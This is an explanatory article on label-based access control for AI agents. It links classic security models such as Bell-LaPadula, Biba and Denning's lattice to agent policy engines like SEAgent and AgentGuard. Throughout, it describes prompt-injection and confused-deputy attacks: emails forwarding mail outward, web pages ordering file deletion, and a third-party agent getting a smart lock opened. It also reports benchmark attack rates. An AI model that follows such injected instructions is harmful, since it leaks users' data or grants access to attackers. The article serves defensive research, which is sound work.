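# Subject and object labels in access control for AI agents

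## Subjects, objects and labels: the terms and the older models behind them

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with which users and programs may read, change or send which data. An AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to tools, such as an email client, a database or a web search, and lets the model's output determine which tool runs next. The agent usually works on someone's behalf and with that person's permissions. If it goes wrong, the result looks much as if that person had leaked a salary list, deleted a folder or given a stranger an administrator's account.

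Labels are one way to limit the damage. The operator attaches a few fixed values to each agent (how reliable it is, what job it does) and to each tool and piece of data (how secret it is, where it came from). Before each tool call, an ordinary program outside the language model compares the labels and allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. Researchers worked out most of this method in the 1970s, largely for the US military, which needed computers that could hold both secret and unclassified files. Designers of agent systems have recently returned to it.

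### How an agent calls a tool, and why text can steer it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent usually calls tools. The application sends the model a prompt that includes a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model outputs a string of tokens whose structure shows whether it is an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the application parses the request, runs the tool (or declines to), appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

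The application therefore controls whether each call runs, which makes it a natural place for a check. The same loop also creates the weakness that makes a check necessary. Each message in the conversation history is marked as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, but the application joins all the messages into one string before each query, and the model computes its next output from the whole string.

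Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, attribute the problem to this lack of separation between prompt and data. A conventional operating system can mark a region of memory as non-executable so that the processor won't run data as code, but language models have no equivalent. A sentence in a stranger's email is in the same context as the user's request, and each of its tokens can affect the model's output.

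Prompt injection attacks exploit this. An attacker places text in content that the agent will read, to make it follow the attacker's instructions. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Kim and colleagues describe a news page with a hidden instruction to delete all the user's files, which the agent can do if it also has access to a command line.

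They also describe a variant called data injection, in which the planted text contains no instructions addressed to the agent. For example, a user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The search returns a guide from a fake repository. The agent follows it as asked, and the guide's commands download and run the attacker's script. A filter for commands aimed at the agent has little to detect here, but a rule based on where the text came from still applies.

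### Why the check sits outside the model

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in tool results, or put a second model in front of it as a filter. Costa and colleagues object that both defences are probabilistic, so they may catch an attack but can't guarantee it. When users are asked to confirm every action, they tire of the prompts and approve them without reading.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on SecAlign, a training-based defence, in a smart-home scenario. The attack combined an owner's harmless request to read out guests' messages with a guest's text ordering the agent to open the front door. The paper reports that the attack remained practical. Because both texts were in one prompt, the test mainly shows that SecAlign does not distinguish between two users, and it is weaker evidence about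 how the defence handles text that arrives through a tool.

A program outside the model decides whether to allow a tool call based on the tool's name and the labels. It doesn't interpret language, so it can't misread it, and it always returns the same decision for the same input. The decision doesn't depend on why the model requested the call, so the check also covers the model's own mistakes. Costa and colleagues point out that models misinterpret users and generate unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy.

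The drawback is that access control has to assume the worst about such a program. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) stated the principle for ordinary software: if we don't know what a program does inside, we must treat every possible flow of information from what it reads to what it writes as one that happens. A language model is an extreme case. Kim and colleagues note that measuring how much one input influenced one output is hard and usually requires inspecting the model's internals, which most commercial services do not permit.

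### The terms

Sandhu separates users from subjects. A user is a human, and a subject is a running program that acts for exactly one user. For example, if John has a top-secret clearance but logs in at the secret level, the programs he starts get only secret-level rights. For AI agents, the subject (some papers write "principal") is the party whose request is being checked, usually an agent acting for a user. Kim and colleagues observe that current agents mostly lack this division, and that by default the whole agent is a single principal with access to every tool.

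The object is what the subject acts on. Sandhu's objects are containers of information, such as files. In an agent system, the object is a tool, a tool's result or a data store. A tool is an awkward object because calling it sends arguments out and brings a result back, so one call is both a write and a read. A web search, for example, returns untrusted text and can also have effects that outsiders observe.

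A label is a value from a fixed list, attached to a subject or an object, which the policy reads.

| Label | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust level | agent | how far the operator relies on the agent, for example low or high |
| Role | agent | a named job that carries a set of permissions |
| Scope | agent | the limited set of resources and operations the operator grants it |
| Boundary | tool | whether the tool acts inside the deployment or reaches outside it |
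| Data sensitivity (also confidentiality) | data, tool result | how harmful disclosure would be |
| Impact level | tool | how much harm the tool's operation could do |
| Integrity label | content or its source | whether it is trusted, or an attacker could have written it |
| Context label | an agent during one run | the combined label of everything the agent has read so far |

A sink is a tool through which data leaves or a consequential change happens. The policy engine is the program outside the model that allows a call, denies it or refers it to a person. An annotation is a field in which a tool's provider describes the tool's behaviour to clients. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes such fields.

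"Sensitivity" has two meanings. Costa and colleagues, like the older literature, apply it to information that someone might disclose. In SEAgent, the system Ji and colleagues built, it means the impact level. Their smart-home scenario labels the tool that opens the front door highly sensitive, although opening a door discloses nothing. A tool that reads payroll data is high in data sensitivity and low in impact, and a door opener is the reverse, so a rule written for one meaning but applied to labels that use the other will let the wrong calls through.

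### An invented office and two rules

A hypothetical small firm runs two agents that share four tools. The coordinator has high trust and handles general office work. The other is a third-party agent with low trust, which the firm installed to book travel.

| Tool | Boundary | What it returns | Impact level | Trust it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_payroll | internal | trusted data, high sensitivity | low | high |
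| search_web | external | untrusted text, low sensitivity | low | low |
| send_email | external sink | a delivery receipt | low | low |
| change_access | internal | a confirmation | high | high |

The firm requires high trust for any tool that returns high-sensitivity data or has a high impact level. Its low impact rating for send_email is debatable, but the danger of an email lies mostly in its contents, which a separate rule covers.

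Write *s* for an agent and *t* for a tool. The first rule compares two fixed labels.

Rule A: deny the call (*s*, *t*) if trust(*s*) < required(*t*).

The second requires keeping track of what the agent has read. Let *c*(*s*) be the sensitivity part of the agent's context label. It starts at low, and after the agent reads a result *o*, the policy engine sets *c*(*s*) to the higher of its current value and sensitivity(*o*).

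Rule B: deny the call (*s*, *t*) if *t* is an external sink and *c*(*s*) = high.

The engine allows any call that neither rule denies. Four situations show what that amounts to.

| Situation | Rule A | Rule B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third-party agent calls read_payroll | denies | no objection | denied |
| At the user's request the coordinator reads the payroll, then calls send_email to send a summary to the firm's outside accountant | no objection | denies | denied |
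| The coordinator reads a web page containing an injection, then calls change_access to give the attacker an account | no objection | no objection | allowed |
| The third-party agent sends the coordinator a message asking for wider access, and the coordinator calls change_access | no objection | no objection | allowed |

Only the first outcome is clearly what the firm would want. The accountant's summary was legitimate work, and the firm bought a policy engine to prevent calls like the two to change_access. The older models explain most of this.

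### Discretionary and mandatory control

The simplest form of access control is a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object, where each cell lists the permitted operations. Under discretionary control, the owner of an object fills in its column. Sandhu shows how this fails. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied and programmed to copy the file and give Harry the right to read the copy. Harry can then read the contents even though the matrix permitted every operation.

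A Trojan horse like Harry's editor is the closest thing in the older literature to an agent under prompt injection, because both use one person's rights to do another person's work. Harry had to build his trick into the program beforehand, but an attacker can redirect an agent with a web page it reads partway through a task.

Mandatory control adds a second test, a comparison of labels, that neither users nor their programs can alter. A security officer attaches the labels, and a request must pass both this test and the matrix. *Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter, treats mandatory access control as another name for military-style systems with ordered levels. The term now has a wider meaning, and SEAgent uses it for central rules over several kinds of label. Rules A and B are mandatory in this wider sense, as long as no agent can call a tool that edits that agent's label. The office's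 change_access is such a tool if it can edit the label of the agent that calls it.

### Bell-LaPadula: no read up, no write down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the formal treatment of mandatory control. In the simplified version Sandhu gives, with λ for the security label:

- *s* may read *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*), the simple-security property, or "no read up";
- *s* may write *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*), the \*-property (pronounced "star"), or "no write down".

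The second condition prevents Harry's editor from leaking Tom's secret file to him. When Dick runs the editor at the secret level, it can read the file, but any copy it makes will also be secret, and Harry has no secret clearance. The condition applies only to programs. A person with a secret clearance may write an unclassified memo, on the assumption that people can be trusted to leave the secrets out.

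The 1976 version is more fine-grained. As reproduced in McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, it gives each subject a clearance *f*ₛ and a current level *f*꜀ that cannot exceed the clearance, and each object a classification *f*ₒ. A subject can read or write an object only if *f*ₛ(*s*) ≥ *f*ₒ(*o*). The \*-property also requires *f*꜀(*s*) ≥ *f*ₒ(*o*) to read, *f*꜀(*s*) = *f*ₒ(*o*) to write, and *f*꜀(*s*) ≤ *f*ₒ(*o*) to append. A designated group of "trusted subjects" is exempt from the \*-property.

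Rule A is close to "no read up" when applied to read_payroll, but not when applied to change_access. Bell-LaPadula lets a low subject write to a high object because this doesn't leak secrets. Sandhu notes the odd result that an unclassified program may damage a secret file, and some systems forbid writing up for this reason. Rule A's ban on the low-trust agent changing access rights comes from a different model.

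Rule B resembles "no write down", but it depends on what the subject has read, while the \*-property compares only levels. Under the \*-property, a coordinator running at the high level could never send an outside email, even with an empty context. Rule B permits outside emails until the payroll enters the context and blocks them afterwards.

Bell and LaPadula also proved a "Basic Security Theorem", which others cited as a reason for confidence in systems built on the model. McLean showed in 1985 how little the theorem establishes. He replaced the \*-property with its opposite, which lets a subject copy secret information into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the result. The theorem is that a system that starts in a state that satisfies its rules, and never makes a change that breaks them, will continue to satisfy them. Similarly, a proof that an agent system's policy engine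 enforces Rule B on every call doesn't establish whether Rule B is a good rule.

### Denning's lattice of labels

The memory in Rule B comes from a different line of work. In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, shifted attention from access to flow. Her model is a list of five things, ⟨*N*, *P*, *SC*, ⊕, →⟩: storage objects, processes, security classes, an operator that combines two classes, and a relation where *A* → *B* means that information in class *A* may move into class *B*. If a program computes a value from objects *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and stores it in *b*, then, writing each object's name for its class, security requires

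*a*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *a*ₙ → *b*.

She argues that the classes must form a lattice. There are finitely many of them, the flow relation is a partial order, there is a lowest class, and *A* ⊕ *B* is the least class into which both *A* and *B* may flow. Most of this follows from consistency. For instance, if data may move from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, a ban on moving it directly from *A* to *C* would be pointless, because a program could move it through *B*.

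The classes can be sets instead of levels in a single ranking. In Sandhu's example, neither salary data nor medical data ranks above the other, and a document that combines them must carry both labels.

In Denning's model, the class of a process can come either from the clearance of the user who owns it or from the classes it has had access to. Rule B takes the second option. The context label combines the classes of everything the agent has read, using Denning's ⊕ operator. An external sink has the lowest class, and information may not flow from a higher class to a lower one. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, tracks this kind of label throughout an agent's run.

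The resemblance is weaker when it comes to tracking dependencies. In an ordinary program, an analyst can see that one variable derives from the payroll and another does not. Denning also handles implicit flows, where an observer of *b* can learn something about *a* from the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0" even when the assignment never runs. Nobody can trace such dependencies inside a language model's context, so Rule B treats the context as a single unit. Once the coordinator has read the payroll, it cannot email the caterer, even about lunch. But the rule stops implicit flows through send_email without any analysis, because it blocks the call whatever the arguments are.

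However, it covers only the tools the firm listed as sinks. Search queries also send text outside the firm, but search_web does not carry the sink label, so a coordinator that has read the payroll can still include a salary in a search query.

Under a scheme like this, the context label only rises. Deliberately lowering a confidentiality label is called declassification, and deliberately raising an integrity label is called endorsement. Sandhu mentions a case where high information may not flow directly to low, but a sanitising process may receive it and pass a cleaned version to low. This breaks the two-step argument for consistency, and he says systems typically handle it as an exception outside the lattice.

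### Biba: the same machinery turned round for integrity

Ken Biba applied similar controls to the question of who may corrupt data. With ω for the integrity label, his best-known rules reverse both comparisons:

- *s* may read *o* only if ω(*s*) ≤ ω(*o*);
- *s* may write *o* only if ω(*s*) ≥ ω(*o*).

Rule A derives from the write condition. It bars a low-trust agent from altering the access list for the same reason that the write condition bars a low-integrity program from altering a high-integrity file.

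In the university lecture slides *Modeling Integrity*, Young lists three policies that Biba proposed in 1977 and adds that only strict integrity, the pair above, had much lasting influence. The other two are at least as interesting for agents.

In the ring policy, labels stay fixed, a subject may read anything, and only the write condition applies. Rule A works this way for change_access. The policy is reasonable if the subject can be relied on to check what it reads before acting on it. A language model facing a prompt injection is a clear example of a subject that cannot, which is why the attacker gets a new account in the office example.

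The low-water-mark policy lets a subject read anything but makes it pay. After *s* reads *o*,

ω(*s*) := min(ω(*s*), ω(*o*)),

and the write condition then uses the lowered value. A coordinator that has read an untrusted web page drops to low integrity, and the engine denies change_access. Neither Rule A nor Rule B contains anything like this. Strict integrity would also have stopped the attack, by forbidding the coordinator to read the web page in the first place, but an assistant that cannot read the web or its own mail is not much of an assistant. The low-water mark has a cost as well. The level never recovers during a run, so one glance at a search result can cost the coordinator its administrative tools until somebody restarts it.

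Sandhu shows that the two families are mathematically equivalent, because reversing the integrity order turns Biba's rules into Bell-LaPadula's. A system can therefore enforce both at once, as long as it keeps a separate label for each. If a single label serves both purposes, a subject can read or write only objects with exactly the same label as its own. A designer who rates agents and data on one scale of "trust" should expect this problem.

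### Roles and attributes

The military models order everything by level. Most businesses think in jobs, and role-based access control follows them. An administrator assigns subjects to roles and permissions to roles, and the system allows an operation when some role connects the two:

allow (*s*, *t*) if there is a role *r* such that *s* holds *r* and *r* includes *t*.

The office could give the third-party agent the role "travel booker", which includes search_web and send_email, and get the same decisions as Rule A. It could not reproduce Rule B with basic roles, because whether an agent holds a role does not depend on what it has read.

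Attribute-based access control is more general. The decision is any true-or-false function of the properties of the subject, the object, the operation and the circumstances:

allow (*s*, *t*) if *P*(attributes of *s*, attributes of *t*, operation, circumstances) is true.

Rule A is a function of this kind, and so is Rule B if the context label counts as an attribute of the agent. A system can be both attribute-based and mandatory, because the first term describes the form of its rules and the second describes who may change them. Ji and colleagues, for example, present SEAgent as a mandatory framework built on attributes.

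### The confused deputy

None of these definitions alone deals with the last row of the office table, where the third-party agent gets what it wants by asking. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an unprivileged party induces a privileged program to act for it. In an Android example from Ji and colleagues, an app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app, which has that permission. Every access check succeeds because each one applies only to the program making the request, not to the party behind it.

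In the office, Rule A requires the coordinator to have enough trust to call change_access, and it does. The injected web page works the same way, except that its author is not a subject in the system and has no trust level to compare. Ji and colleagues list messages between agents as a separate route of attack, alongside unauthorised tool calls by third-party agents and injections through tool results, retrieved documents and the user's own query.

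A low-water mark would cover the office case if the policy engine treated messages from the third-party agent as low-integrity. The coordinator would then lose change_access whenever the booking agent reported a hotel reservation, which is a serious drawback because such reports arrive all day.

Android has a related problem called collusion, in which two apps pool their permissions. For example, one app reads the user's Gmail credentials and passes them to another that has internet access. In the office example, the coordinator reads the payroll and passes it to the third-party agent, which sends the email. Rule B as written tracks what each agent has read, so it applies to the third-party agent only if the coordinator's message arrives with its high label still attached, which the two rules don't guarantee.

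### How researchers measure the attacks

Much of the evidence on these defences comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent everyday tasks with simulated tools and plants prompt injections in the content those tools return. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. An agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also report how many of the users' tasks the agent completes.

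Kim and colleagues combine the two into a "secure utility rate", which measures useful performance that also withstands attack. On AgentDojo, an ordinary agent scored 27.84 per cent and their protected design scored 55.67 per cent, while the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded dropped to zero. If no attacks succeeded, most of the 44 points separating the protected design from a perfect score are presumably tasks the agent didn't complete. The zero covers only the attacks in the test set, and an attacker who knows how a defence works can write new ones.

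## Fixed labels on agents and tools, checked by one central policy

Before either agent starts work, somebody at the office decides that the coordinator deserves high trust, payroll data is highly sensitive, and send_email is an external sink. Rules A and B depend on these judgments, and the policy engine only applies them. Two systems from 2026, SEAgent (January) and AgentGuard (May), extend this arrangement to larger collections of agents and tools. In both, an operator attaches the labels in advance and one central policy covers every call.

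The main attraction of this design is that its decisions are repeatable, so an auditor can find out why the engine refused a past call by looking up the labels and working through the rules by hand. Ji and colleagues defend SEAgent's fixed labels on these grounds and consider predictability especially valuable in safety-critical uses.

Labels also keep the policy short. One test set contains 80 tools, which makes 6,400 ordered pairs, too many to write a rule for each. A rule about "any tool that returns unverified text, followed by any tool that can do harm" covers all of them. When the operator installs another tool, someone has to label it, but the rules stay the same.

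The engine also doesn't need information about the user's intent. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set of actions that the user's request requires, and they concede that this set is often unknown in advance. Fixed labels avoid the problem by forbidding flows that are dangerous under most requests. But the engine then refuses legitimate requests that produce the same pattern of calls, and much of the argument over this approach is about how often that happens.

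### What SEAgent labels

SEAgent attaches five labels to each tool, two to each database and one to each agent. Agents retrieve passages from these databases to add to their prompts, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

| Label | Belongs to | Values | What the operator judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | tools | LOCAL, EXTERNAL, PHYSICAL | whether the tool works on the local system, an outside service or a device |
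| Action | tools | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | whether it retrieves information, changes it or sets something in motion |
| Sensitivity | tools | LOW, MODERATE, HIGH | how much harm the operation could do |
| Privacy | tools, databases | GENERAL, PERSONAL | whether the result contains personal information |
| Integrity | tools, agents, databases | TRUSTED, UNFILTERED | whether somebody has verified the content or its source |

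For example, a tool that unlocks a front door is labeled PHYSICAL, EXECUTE and HIGH. Its last two labels are GENERAL and TRUSTED because it returns only a confirmation. A tool that reads Gmail messages is labeled EXTERNAL, READ, PERSONAL and UNFILTERED. It is UNFILTERED because anybody can send an email.

The Gmail reader's sensitivity is HIGH even though it changes nothing. In their labeling instructions, Ji and colleagues reserve HIGH for operations that could cause irreversible damage or financial loss, or that read the user's private data. SEAgent's "sensitivity" is therefore mostly an impact level with some data sensitivity mixed in. A rule against high-sensitivity tools will restrict some reading as well as the obviously dangerous operations.

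SEAgent gives agents only the integrity label, so it has no roles and no scale of trust levels. It does not label users. Instead, it keeps a separate context, memory and record of flows for each user, so that a guest's text never shares a prompt with the owner's. Ji and colleagues argue that this separation prevents one user from affecting another's run, but they did not test this claim.

None of the five labels describes a tool's arguments. The model fills those in, and an attacker may be able to influence them. Ji and colleagues showed this by planting a false ID in a message that CaMeL, another defence, was processing. Their policy language does allow optional tests on arguments, such as whether a web address belongs to a particular domain.

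### One round as a graph

SEAgent divides an agent system's work into rounds, each of which starts with a user's request and ends when no agent makes another call. During a round, SEAgent builds a directed graph whose nodes are users, agents, tool calls and databases, and whose arrows show where information could have moved.

The graph starts with one arrow, from the user to the first agent. When an agent requests a tool, SEAgent adds a node for that call, stores the arguments on it and draws an arrow to it from the agent. If the tool returns a result, SEAgent draws a second arrow back to the agent. Retrieving a passage adds an arrow from the database to the agent, and a message between agents adds one from sender to recipient.

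If the coordinator searches the web and then requests change_access, the graph contains the path search_web → coordinator → change_access, whether or not the web page influenced the request. SEAgent does not try to determine what influenced the model, so it makes the same pessimistic assumption that Sandhu recommended for any program whose inner workings are unknown.

### Goal, Path and Rule

Each policy has three lines, in a syntax that borrows from SELinux, a mandatory access control system for Linux. The Goal line gives the action (deny, allow or ask the user). The Path line describes a pattern in the graph, and the Rule line specifies which labels the nodes on that path must have. A policy takes effect only if the graph contains a matching path and the labels on its nodes satisfy the rule.

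Ji and colleagues wrote four policies for their tests, all with the goal "deny":

- After an external tool has returned unfiltered content, deny any writing or executing tool of moderate or high sensitivity.
- After a high-sensitivity tool has returned personal data, deny the email-sending tool.
- After an agent has retrieved a passage from an unfiltered database, deny any tool whose sensitivity is above low.
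- If an unfiltered agent is behind a request, deny any tool whose sensitivity is above low.

The first and third work like a crude low-water mark, since an agent that reads untrusted content loses its more powerful tools until the round ends. The second is almost Rule B. The fourth matches neither of the office's two rules, because it applies to agents further back in the chain than the one making the call.

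### The smart lock

In SEAgent's notation, the fourth policy is:

```
Goal deny
Path agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")
```

Here `$A` and `$B` are names for whichever nodes fill those positions, and the asterisk stands for any node.

Ji and colleagues wrote it with a particular attack in mind, which they carried out on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a web browser application with its own search agent from a third-party repository. The user cannot see the search agent's system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before any search. The next time the user looks something up, the search agent broadcasts that request to every agent in the house, and the smart-lock agent calls UnlockDoor.

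The search agent never had access to UnlockDoor, but the lock agent did, so a check like Rule A would have allowed the call. With SEAgent, the same attack goes as follows.

1. Before the run, the operator labels the browser's agent UNFILTERED, since nobody has verified it, and UnlockDoor HIGH.
2. The user's query adds an arrow from the user to the browser agent.
3. The broadcast adds an arrow from the browser agent to the lock agent.
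4. The lock agent requests UnlockDoor. SEAgent adds the call to the graph and compares the graph with its policies before the tool runs.
5. The path browser agent → lock agent → UnlockDoor fits the pattern. The first node is UNFILTERED and the last is not LOW, so SEAgent denies the call and warns the user.

This addresses the confused deputy problem because the decision now depends on who started the chain. In a broadcast system, however, it could also block legitimate work. Every message from the search agent reaches every other agent, so after it has reported anything, even a restaurant's opening hours, SEAgent would deny all the others any tool above low sensitivity for the rest of the round. If the user had asked the system to find a restaurant and then book it, the booking would fail.

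It is also unclear what the asterisk matches. Ji and colleagues say the policy stops an untrusted agent from calling a sensitive tool either directly or through others. But their pseudocode only compares a pattern with paths of the same length. The pattern above has three nodes and a direct call from the browser agent to UnlockDoor has two, so an engine that followed the pseudocode literally would miss the direct call.

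The same problem affects longer chains. Ji and colleagues describe a variant in which the search agent is benign but a web page injects the request to unlock the door. That path has four nodes, running from the search tool through the search agent and the lock agent to UnlockDoor. Their working code may well handle both cases. Anyone reimplementing the system from the pseudocode should write separate patterns for different lengths, or define the asterisk to match any number of nodes, including none.

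### Which policy applies

Two policies can conflict over the same call. SEAgent's engine sorts policies by specificity, putting those with more explicitly named node types and fewer wildcards first. It applies the first policy whose path and rule both match. If none match, it allows the call.

If actions are allowed by default, the operator must foresee each dangerous pattern. Denying by default would require a policy for each harmless pattern, and a new installation would do almost nothing until somebody had written many such policies. Ji and colleagues chose the more practical option, allowing by default. They present their four policies as a baseline for operators to extend and do not claim that the set is complete.

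When a policy's goal is "ask", SEAgent shows the user the path it matched and a short explanation of the risk. The user can refuse (the default), allow the call for this round, or always allow the pattern. For the last option, SEAgent creates an "allow" policy for that exact path and gives it priority from then on.

Permanently allowing a path is convenient but risky. Suppose the office has changed the first policy from "deny" to "ask", and a user permanently allows search_web → coordinator → send_email because the coordinator often looks up a venue and emails the details to clients. If the new policy contains only the path, it also permits an email triggered by instructions injected into a web page, because both cases produce the same path.

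The sorting order makes this worse. In a round where the coordinator reads both the payroll and a web page before emailing, the permanent exception is the most specific match, so the engine would allow the call without checking the policy that protects personal data. None of the four policies in the evaluation prompts the user, so the reported results don't measure how people use the option.

### What happens between rounds

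People don't always put their whole request in one message, so SEAgent needs a rule for what to keep between messages. Ji and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. If the graph persists from round to round, a web search for one request will make a later, unrelated request for a photo look like an attack. If SEAgent clears the graph but not the agent's context, an attacker can plant a delayed instruction. For example, a malicious search result might contain an instruction to grant location access at the next request, and by then the graph would no longer show where the instruction came from.

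SEAgent therefore clears both after each round. It keeps past user queries, tool results and retrieved passages in a store, each with a number and a record of its origin. When a new request arrives, a separate language model reads the store and returns the numbers of the entries that seem relevant. SEAgent copies those entries into the agent's context and redraws the arrows from their original sources.

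This puts a language model inside a system whose decisions are advertised as deterministic. Ji and colleagues argue that it is safe because the model can only choose entries, not rewrite them or remove their origins. A poisoned web page retrieved from the store is therefore no more dangerous than when it arrived, and the same policies apply to it. The argument seems right as far as it goes. If the model fails to choose an entry the agent needs, the agent becomes less useful but not obviously less secure.

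The graph loses the original source of text that an agent saves and later reads back. If the coordinator copies a paragraph from a web page into a file in one round and opens the file in the next, the graph shows the file-reading tool as the source. Whether the paragraph still counts as untrusted depends on how the operator labelled that tool. Ji and colleagues' example labels mark a note-reading tool's output UNFILTERED for much this reason, but the label applies to every note, including those the user typed.

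### The attack tests

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that puts each tool in a separate compartment with its own language model and uses a central model to plan the work. They ran the comparison on two benchmarks, AgentDojo, which has 74 tools, and InjecAgent, which has 80. A language model proposed the labels for both benchmarks, and people corrected them.

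InjecAgent contains attacks that trick the agent into calling a harmful tool and attacks that steal private data by email. The researchers added a third group by moving the harmful instructions into passages that the agent retrieves from a database. All the figures below are attack success rates, and the ranges cover the categories of harm within each group.

| Test | Undefended agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
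|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all attacks | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, harmful tool calls | 7.19–21.76% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43.32–46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned retrieval | 49.67–80.00% | 42.98–54.55% through the planner, 3.27–5.88% through a compartment | 0% |

Without a defence, the attack success rate on AgentDojo ranged from 10.42 per cent in travel tasks to 84.13 per cent in a simulated Slack workspace. IsolateGPT already stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks. SEAgent's clearest advantage is against poisoned retrieval, where text from the database can corrupt the plan that IsolateGPT checks everything else against.

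On InjecAgent, Ji and colleagues also counted how often a policy fired. The figures track the undefended agent's failures fairly closely. For theft of financial data, for example, a policy fired in 50.00 per cent of tests, and the undefended agent leaked data in 46.08 per cent. This suggests that the policies stopped calls that a hijacked model had requested.

Ji and colleagues do not report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks SEAgent completed. This is a serious omission, because the labels suggest that SEAgent may block some of those tasks. The tool that fetches received emails is labeled EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED, and send_email is labeled EXECUTE and MODERATE. Under the first policy, an agent that has read the user's inbox cannot then send an email. The second policy forbids the same thing, because the inbox is also labeled PERSONAL and HIGH. Both policies would therefore block a request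 to read a message and reply to it, so the zero on AgentDojo could come with a large loss in ordinary task completion that nobody has measured.

There is even less evidence on attacks against multi-agent systems. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for untrusted agents or confused deputies, and they tested the defence only on the smart-lock case. That case shows that the mechanism can work, but one case isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and the same people created both the policy and the attack.

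### The usefulness tests

To test SEAgent on ordinary work, the researchers used API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools and 214 tasks. It supplies the earlier turns of a conversation, and the agent has to produce the next one. This format doesn't suit SEAgent well, because a flow in the supplied turns might trigger a policy before the agent has done anything.

They ran the benchmark in two ways to work around this. In the first, a language model rewrote each conversation as a single request, which the agents completed in one round without SEAgent's memory. The second used the original conversations, with the earlier turns placed in the memory. Correctness is the share of tool calls and arguments that match the expected ones, and a false positive is a harmless task that the system flags as an attack.

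| Tools in the task | Single request: undefended | Single request: SEAgent | SEAgent's false positives | Original conversation: undefended | Original conversation: SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% | 66.67% | 77.78% |

SEAgent's false positive rates are low. IsolateGPT's were higher for tasks with one tool (5.26 per cent) and two tools (18.31 per cent), but the systems were nearly level for tasks with three or more, at 5.13 per cent for SEAgent and 5.88 per cent for IsolateGPT. SEAgent's 5.13 per cent represents only two of about 39 tasks, so one more error would have changed the rate noticeably. Both tasks involved a Wikipedia tool with an UNFILTERED label.

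These rates probably make the policies look better than they are, though. The first policy applies only when data comes from an external, unfiltered source, and many of API-Bank's tools, including those for meetings, alarms, agendas and health records, are labeled LOCAL. The policy would apply far more often to an assistant that works with email and web pages.

In the single-request runs, SEAgent's correctness was higher than the undefended agent's in two rows and about 8 points lower in the other. The lower row had no false positives, so blocked calls can't explain the difference, though some of it may be ordinary variation between runs. The drop in correctness on two-tool tasks in the original conversations, from 74.39 to 50.00 per cent, is harder to attribute to such variation.

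Ji and colleagues call the difference between the overall averages, 72.97 and 68.29 per cent, modest, but those averages hide the drop. They omitted false positives from this protocol, so it's unclear whether the policies blocked necessary calls or the memory failed to return necessary information. The memory also added time. A one-tool task took 5.79 seconds on average, compared with 1.83 seconds without SEAgent.

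Ji and colleagues also tested SEAgent on a multi-agent benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, with 30 travel tasks for nine agents and 30 mortgage tasks for five. They switched off labelling and enforcement for this test, because the benchmark's tools are only descriptions whose results a language model simulates, and they decided they could not label such tools. SEAgent's overall success rate was slightly higher than that of a plain network of agents in travel (74.24 against 71.97 per cent) and clearly higher in mortgages (63.11 against 52.46 per cent). The improvement may be due to SEAgent's memory, but the test does not show whether access control harms multi-agent work.

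In the same run, a policy check took 5.86 milliseconds on average in the travel tasks and 3.07 in the mortgage tasks, which is negligible beside a language model's response time. The decision engine had no labels to compare, so SEAgent's checks would involve more work in actual use. Even if they took ten times as long, the delay would hardly matter to a user.

### AgentGuard: one server for many agents

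*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set of labels but puts more emphasis on practical use. It is designed to sit in front of agents a company already runs, with about ten lines of new code in each.

A small client library sits between the agent and its tools. When the model requests a tool call, the client sends the details to a central control server, which evaluates the policy and returns a decision. The client then runs the tool or blocks it. One server can handle agents on many machines, so a company can change a rule for all of them at once. Staff can see in a web interface which rule matched each call.

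The agent's program supplies the information about the subject. In the example from AgentGuard's *Quick Deployment*, the program declares an agent ID, a session ID, the role "default", a trust level of 1 and a short description of its goal. The developer types these values into the agent's own code, so the policy is only as reliable as what the developer enters. The common roles are basic, default, privileged and system.

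Tools in AgentGuard have a boundary (internal, external or privileged), a sensitivity (low, moderate or high), an integrity label (trusted or unfiltered) and any number of free-form tags. Policies can also refer to a call's arguments, its target address, the agent's scope and the session history. The guide to the policy language, *DSL Basic Structure*, includes a minimal rule that stops any agent with a trust level below 2 from running operating system commands. The rule's ON line selects the tool, its CONDITION line tests the agent's trust level, much as Rule A does, and its POLICY line gives the action, in this case denying the call.

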